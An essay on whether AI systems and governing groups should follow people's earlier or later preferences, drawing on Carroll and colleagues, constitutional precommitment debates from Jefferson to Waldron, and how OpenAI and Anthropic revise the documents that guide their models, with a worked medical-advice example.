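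A system that follows people's initial preferences can also influence them in ways that make them unhappy. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

The figures for Bob don't prove that the initial standard is right, because the same figures could describe a boy who hates piano lessons until he learns to play. Most people would then favor his later preferences. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make influence look desirable. A record of who preferred what, and when, may therefore not be enough to choose a standard.

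Looking only one step ahead would stop the system from converting Bob, because the first round scores −100. But it would also favour clickbait, which people enjoy at first but which later makes them distrust the recommendations. Another standard uses the preferences Bob would have developed without the system. This avoids locking in his initial views but gives the system no credit for helping him improve on the views he would have reached alone. A stricter version judges each round by Bob's preferences at the time but forbids any influence on how they develop. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it permits is to do nothing.

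Carroll and colleagues discuss proposals to use a "privileged" set of preferences, such as Bob's reflective preferences, the ones he would have if he were well informed and thought carefully. These seem to avoid relying on any of his actual selves, but someone has to decide what counts as careful thought, and that choice may settle the outcome. In the kidney study, for example, we would have to decide whether using fewer features showed reflection or fatigue. The standard also does not rule out unwelcome influence. If Derek kept his ambition after careful thought, the system would still push him into a life he hated.

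Carroll and colleagues themselves propose accepting influence only if every set of preferences the person could come to have ranks the result at least as high as having no system. A tutor could pass this test if the pupil would approve of the lessons both before and after taking them. But the test gives a veto to versions of the person who may never exist. Bob as he is now would veto being shown conspiracy theories, which seems right, but a version of Derek who hated poetry could veto even mild encouragement to write. The more ways a system can change people, the more possible versions of them have a veto, so a very persuasive system might have to do nothing.

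## Should earlier collective judgments bind later ones?

Better sampling can't tell a group whether to keep an earlier decision once its view has really changed. Political theorists have argued about this question since the American and French revolutions, usually about constitutions. Some think earlier decisions bind, while others think each generation should govern itself. Hayashi thinks later judges should keep the form of the earlier reasoning but not the particular weights. In practice, most constitutions remain binding until people change them through a set procedure. AI developers have begun to describe how they revise the documents that guide their models.

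### Why a group might tie its own hands

Suppose a village wants someone to build a mill. Building it would cost the miller 6, running it would earn him 9, and the villagers would gain 5 from having flour nearby. The village promises not to tax him. But once the mill stands, the villagers could take 8 of his 9, and he couldn't take the building back. He would end up 5 worse off than if he had never come. If he expects this, he stays away and the villagers get nothing. If the village can't break its promise, he builds the mill and the villagers gain 5, so they are better off being unable to change their minds. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the general argument about economic policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

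Constantly reopening decisions also wastes work when nobody is exploiting anyone. If a bridge takes five years to build, and each annual vote has a one in five chance of cancelling it, the village will finish only about a third of the bridges it starts, even if each vote is reasonable on its own.

The best-known example of binding oneself is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), used the story to explain why a rational person might remove some of his own options. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he was more sceptical about extending the idea to constitutions, because the people who write them often want to bind others, such as their opponents or a future majority. The writers are also not always calmer than the people they bind, since countries tend to write constitutions in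 a crisis.

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), Stephen Holmes defends constitutional limits by comparing some of them to the rules of grammar, which restrict what we can say but also make it possible to say anything. An electorate can't decide anything until it has rules about who votes and how votes are counted, and a generation that inherits those rules can govern without having to settle them first. This is a good argument for inheriting procedures, but it gives much less support to inherited policies, because a later electorate can use the old voting rules to overturn them.

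### Why later generations might refuse

In 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. He thought every law and constitution should expire after that time, because a majority of those who had agreed to it would be dead. He didn't think the power to repeal a law was enough, because factions, corruption and unequal representation could stop a majority from using it.

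Madison replied that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, such as the War of Independence. He also feared that property would lose its value as each expiry date approached. His hardest objection to answer was that people come of age every day rather than once every 19 years. If nobody could be bound without personally agreeing, every new adult would have to approve every law, so Madison relied on tacit consent.

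Thomas Paine's position in *Rights of Man* (1791) is easier to defend. He denied that any parliament could bind posterity forever, but thought an old law remained in force as long as the living could repeal it and chose not to. For an AI system, the users correspond to the living, rather than the annotators. Annotators may leave after a few weeks, but a rule doesn't stop binding just because they have left, if the same users still live under it.

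The United States Constitution shows how binding can entrench old values. It barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment lifting this restriction sooner. The people the restriction harmed most had no say in adopting it. A later majority that wanted to end the trade in 1800 would not have been giving in to temptation, as Ulysses would have been if he had steered toward the Sirens.

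Jeremy Waldron makes this point generally in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knows beforehand that the Sirens will distort his judgment, whereas a later electorate may reject a rule after thinking about it carefully. Waldron imagines a woman who wavers between two religious views, settles on one, and gives a friend the keys to her theological library so that she can't reconsider. When she asks for the keys back, it is far from clear that the friend should refuse. The mill is different because the villagers foresaw the reason they now have for breaking their promise.

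The same disagreement arises over AI systems. An instruction to do what people want can mean the particular things they wanted when the developer trained the system, or whatever they want when it acts. Supporters of following current preferences argue that moral views tend to improve, and that a widely used system with fixed values could make it harder for people to develop new values. The first claim is disputable, but the second doesn't depend on it.

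Later generations would need to be able to change even a system that warns people away from buried nuclear waste, because its wording would have to be updated as languages change. They would also need protection against tampering, since anyone who wants to switch the system off may have bad intentions. That is a reason to make changes difficult, but not to rule them out.

Following current preferences also differs from following predicted ones. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on this from the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. A model that privately decides "what future society should choose" would be substituting its own judgment for people's. The model may help a user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of her decision as one she has already made. By the same reasoning, a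 developer couldn't replace the next round of public input with a model's prediction of the result.

### Keeping the reasoning but not the verdict

Hayashi wants a later judge to decide "as an independent thinker" rather than carry out old orders, but his theory may not leave her much freedom. In the fable, Ant starts with a weight of 0.5, inequality aversion is 1, and Ant's weight rises to 0.731 by winter. Suppose a winter judge accepts all the facts and Hayashi's axioms but thinks a weight of 0.6 would be fairer. To reach 0.6 consistently, she would have to change the summer ranking in one of two ways.

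| | Ant's starting weight | Starting inequality aversion | Ant's winter weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original summer ranking | 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Change only inequality aversion | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.6 |
| Change only the starting weight | 0.356 | 1 | 0.6 |

She can make neither change, because the summer judges have already chosen both numbers. In Hayashi's first theorem, the starting numbers and the history determine every later weight, so the independent thinker would reach the same verdict as someone who only did the arithmetic.

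If the winter judge used a weight of 0.6 anyway and kept inequality aversion at 0.9, its proper value for winter, Grasshopper would get about 0.27 of the remaining unit of food instead of nothing. The judge's ranking would still satisfy all six axioms, but it would reverse the summer plan that Ant had relied on when he saved.

Hayashi's supporters could compare the judge to someone checking a mathematical proof, who isn't free to reject the theorem but isn't simply obeying its author either. The comparison seems right for the updating rule, which the judge can derive herself, but it doesn't work for the starting weights, which she has to accept from someone else. She has more freedom if nobody recorded a starting ranking, as in Hayashi's example of a dispute with no prior contract. She must then work out what the parties would have found agreeable, and two careful judges could easily disagree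 about that.

A looser version of the idea is to write down the reasons for a decision and let later judges apply them. In *Claude new constitution*, which announces a document on the values and behaviour of its Claude models, Anthropic says it has explained its intentions and the reasons behind them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* contrasts this with the shorter list of principles Anthropic used before. Anthropic gives reasons to help a model generalize, but whoever revises the document can also check whether the reasons still hold. Unlike Hayashi's formulas, recorded reasons don't settle the next verdict, which gives later judges freedom but makes their decisions harder to predict.

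### Keeping a decision until a procedure changes it

Groups that want some stability without permanent commitments usually choose a procedure for revising earlier judgments. The details of that procedure determine who benefits when members can't agree or fail to act.

| Procedure | What happens if nobody acts | Who gains from this |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause, which sets an expiry date | The rule lapses | Its opponents |
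| Supermajority for repeal | The rule stays | Its supporters |
| Scheduled review | Depends on the terms of the review | Whoever sets the terms |

Jefferson proposed that all laws expire after a fixed period. Supermajority requirements can be just as lopsided in the other direction, favouring earlier decisions over later ones. If 51 per cent of voters can adopt a rule but repealing it takes two thirds, the rule will survive even after 60 per cent have turned against it.

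A small margin is easier to justify, because it prevents changes due to chance. Suppose 52 per cent of a population supports a rule, and a developer reviews it every year by asking 1,000 people chosen at random. In any given year, the chance that a majority of the sample opposes the rule is about 10 per cent. Over five years, the chance of at least one such reversal is about 40 per cent. If repeal required 55 per cent opposition, an accidental reversal would almost never happen. But if opposition in the population really rose to 60 per cent, the next review would almost certainly detect it. The drawback is that when opinion is closely divided, whichever rule came first stays in place.

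Somebody has to choose the revision procedure, and that procedure can't be the source of its own authority. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, every state had to agree to an amendment. The delegates who drafted its replacement decided that approval by nine of the thirteen states would be enough to bring the new constitution into force among those nine. They also wrote a new amendment procedure for their successors. A revision procedure therefore binds only as long as enough people go on accepting it, and those who write it have an advantage that later voters lack.

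In AI development, the company chooses the procedure. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one round of public input on the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. The researchers told a model to rank the answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. They then proposed changes to the Spec based on some of the disagreements. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside.

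OpenAI also said that the higher a change came in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions, the less likely the company was to adopt it. This resembles a supermajority requirement, except that nobody outside the company knows how much public support a change needs. Some caution was reasonable, because participants judged individual answers without considering risks such as mass manipulation. But OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with the participants, so they couldn't say whether it had understood their views.

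According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a revision to the Spec, and staff from a range of departments approve the final version. Reasons for revising include public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in safety policy and new capabilities. OpenAI compares the Spec partly to a constitution and partly to case law, and argues that publishing the rules constrains change because the company must then change them openly. It wants the document to evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target".

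OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, ten weeks after the previous version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the revision as a reorganization around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company said it would keep improving the document as it learned from research, real-world use and feedback. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI invited comments on its proposed values and trade-offs.

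The public change log let outsiders see what had changed. OpenAI moved a rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the highest level of the hierarchy to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted this, though he reported an AI model's opinion that it made no practical difference. He objected more strongly to how OpenAI treated the sections on loving humanity and being curious, which it cut back as part of retiring its "style guidance". Publishing a change doesn't settle whether it is minor, and the company that makes the change also decides how to label it.

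Anthropic makes a broader but vaguer commitment. The Decoder reports that the company calls its constitution a "living document" and that it sought advice from outside experts and earlier Claude models. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* calls for a firmer commitment, under which Anthropic would always consult Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and would say publicly if it overrode either of them. Anthropic could still change anything, and the public would not have a say.

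*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* also argues that Anthropic can't really withdraw the document, because the text and discussion of it will spread. If later models learn from that material, an old version could keep influencing them after Anthropic has formally replaced it. A revision procedure would then determine which text is official without fully controlling the influence of earlier versions.

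### A rule on medical advice

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people, and 580 support a rule that lets its chatbot explain medicines but not recommend changing a dose. The developer adopts the rule. A year later, 560 of 1,000 new participants reject it. If both groups are random samples, chance can't plausibly explain such a large shift. The second vote would be enough to repeal the rule if repeal required 55 per cent, but not if it required two-thirds.

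Paine would let the second round decide, while someone who thinks earlier decisions bind later ones would keep the rule. Before choosing, the developer should check whether the two rounds disagreed. If it used OpenAI's method, participants ranked answers to particular prompts, and researchers inferred the rule from the rankings. The first set of prompts might have been about blood thinners and the second about cold remedies, in which case both groups could be right. OpenAI acknowledges that the only way to get a definite answer is to go back to people and ask them directly about the proposed change.

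If the disagreement is real, the next question is whether the later group is the same agent as the earlier one. The participants are different people, so nobody in the second round has broken a promise. Most of the users may be the same, but they have a right to change their minds. But the developer has existed throughout, and if it promised a hospital that the rule would last two years, new participants can't release it from that promise.

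Even without a promise, people may have relied on the rule. A clinic might have recommended the chatbot to patients because the chatbot wouldn't tell them to change their doses. The clinic has a good claim to advance notice, but not to control over what everyone else can ask. The chatbot's developer could change the default and let the clinic keep the old rule for its own patients. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI already lets developers who build on its models override many defaults in their own applications.

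People who rely on a rule also need to know whether it has changed. In 2025, rumours spread online that ChatGPT had changed how it handled medical and legal topics. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reported that OpenAI's change log showed no recent change on sensitive topics, and that earlier versions already included a warning about advice that requires a licence.

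If people originally supported the rule because chatbots often got doses wrong, the developer can test whether its current model still makes those errors. If they thought a doctor should be responsible for such decisions, better accuracy doesn't remove that reason. Participants' written explanations could show which reason mattered more, so the developer should keep them along with the votes. A follower of Hayashi would also ask whether the second verdict follows from the first round's principles and the new facts. But if people have come to care more about making their own medical choices, they now reject those principles, and it is hard to see why they should have to base their new verdict on them.

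Lifting the rule could lead to a fatal wrong dose, but keeping it could irreversibly harm someone who can't see a doctor and goes on taking too much. The developer can reduce both risks by first lifting the rule for medicines where a small error does little damage, then checking the results before going further. For more dangerous medicines, it should keep the rule until it has tested the model's advice, even though 56 per cent of the second group want the rule lifted. If the model does well and the clinic has had notice, the first vote is not a good reason to keep the rule unless people still want a doctor to be responsible for the decision. The second round suggests that most of them don't want this.
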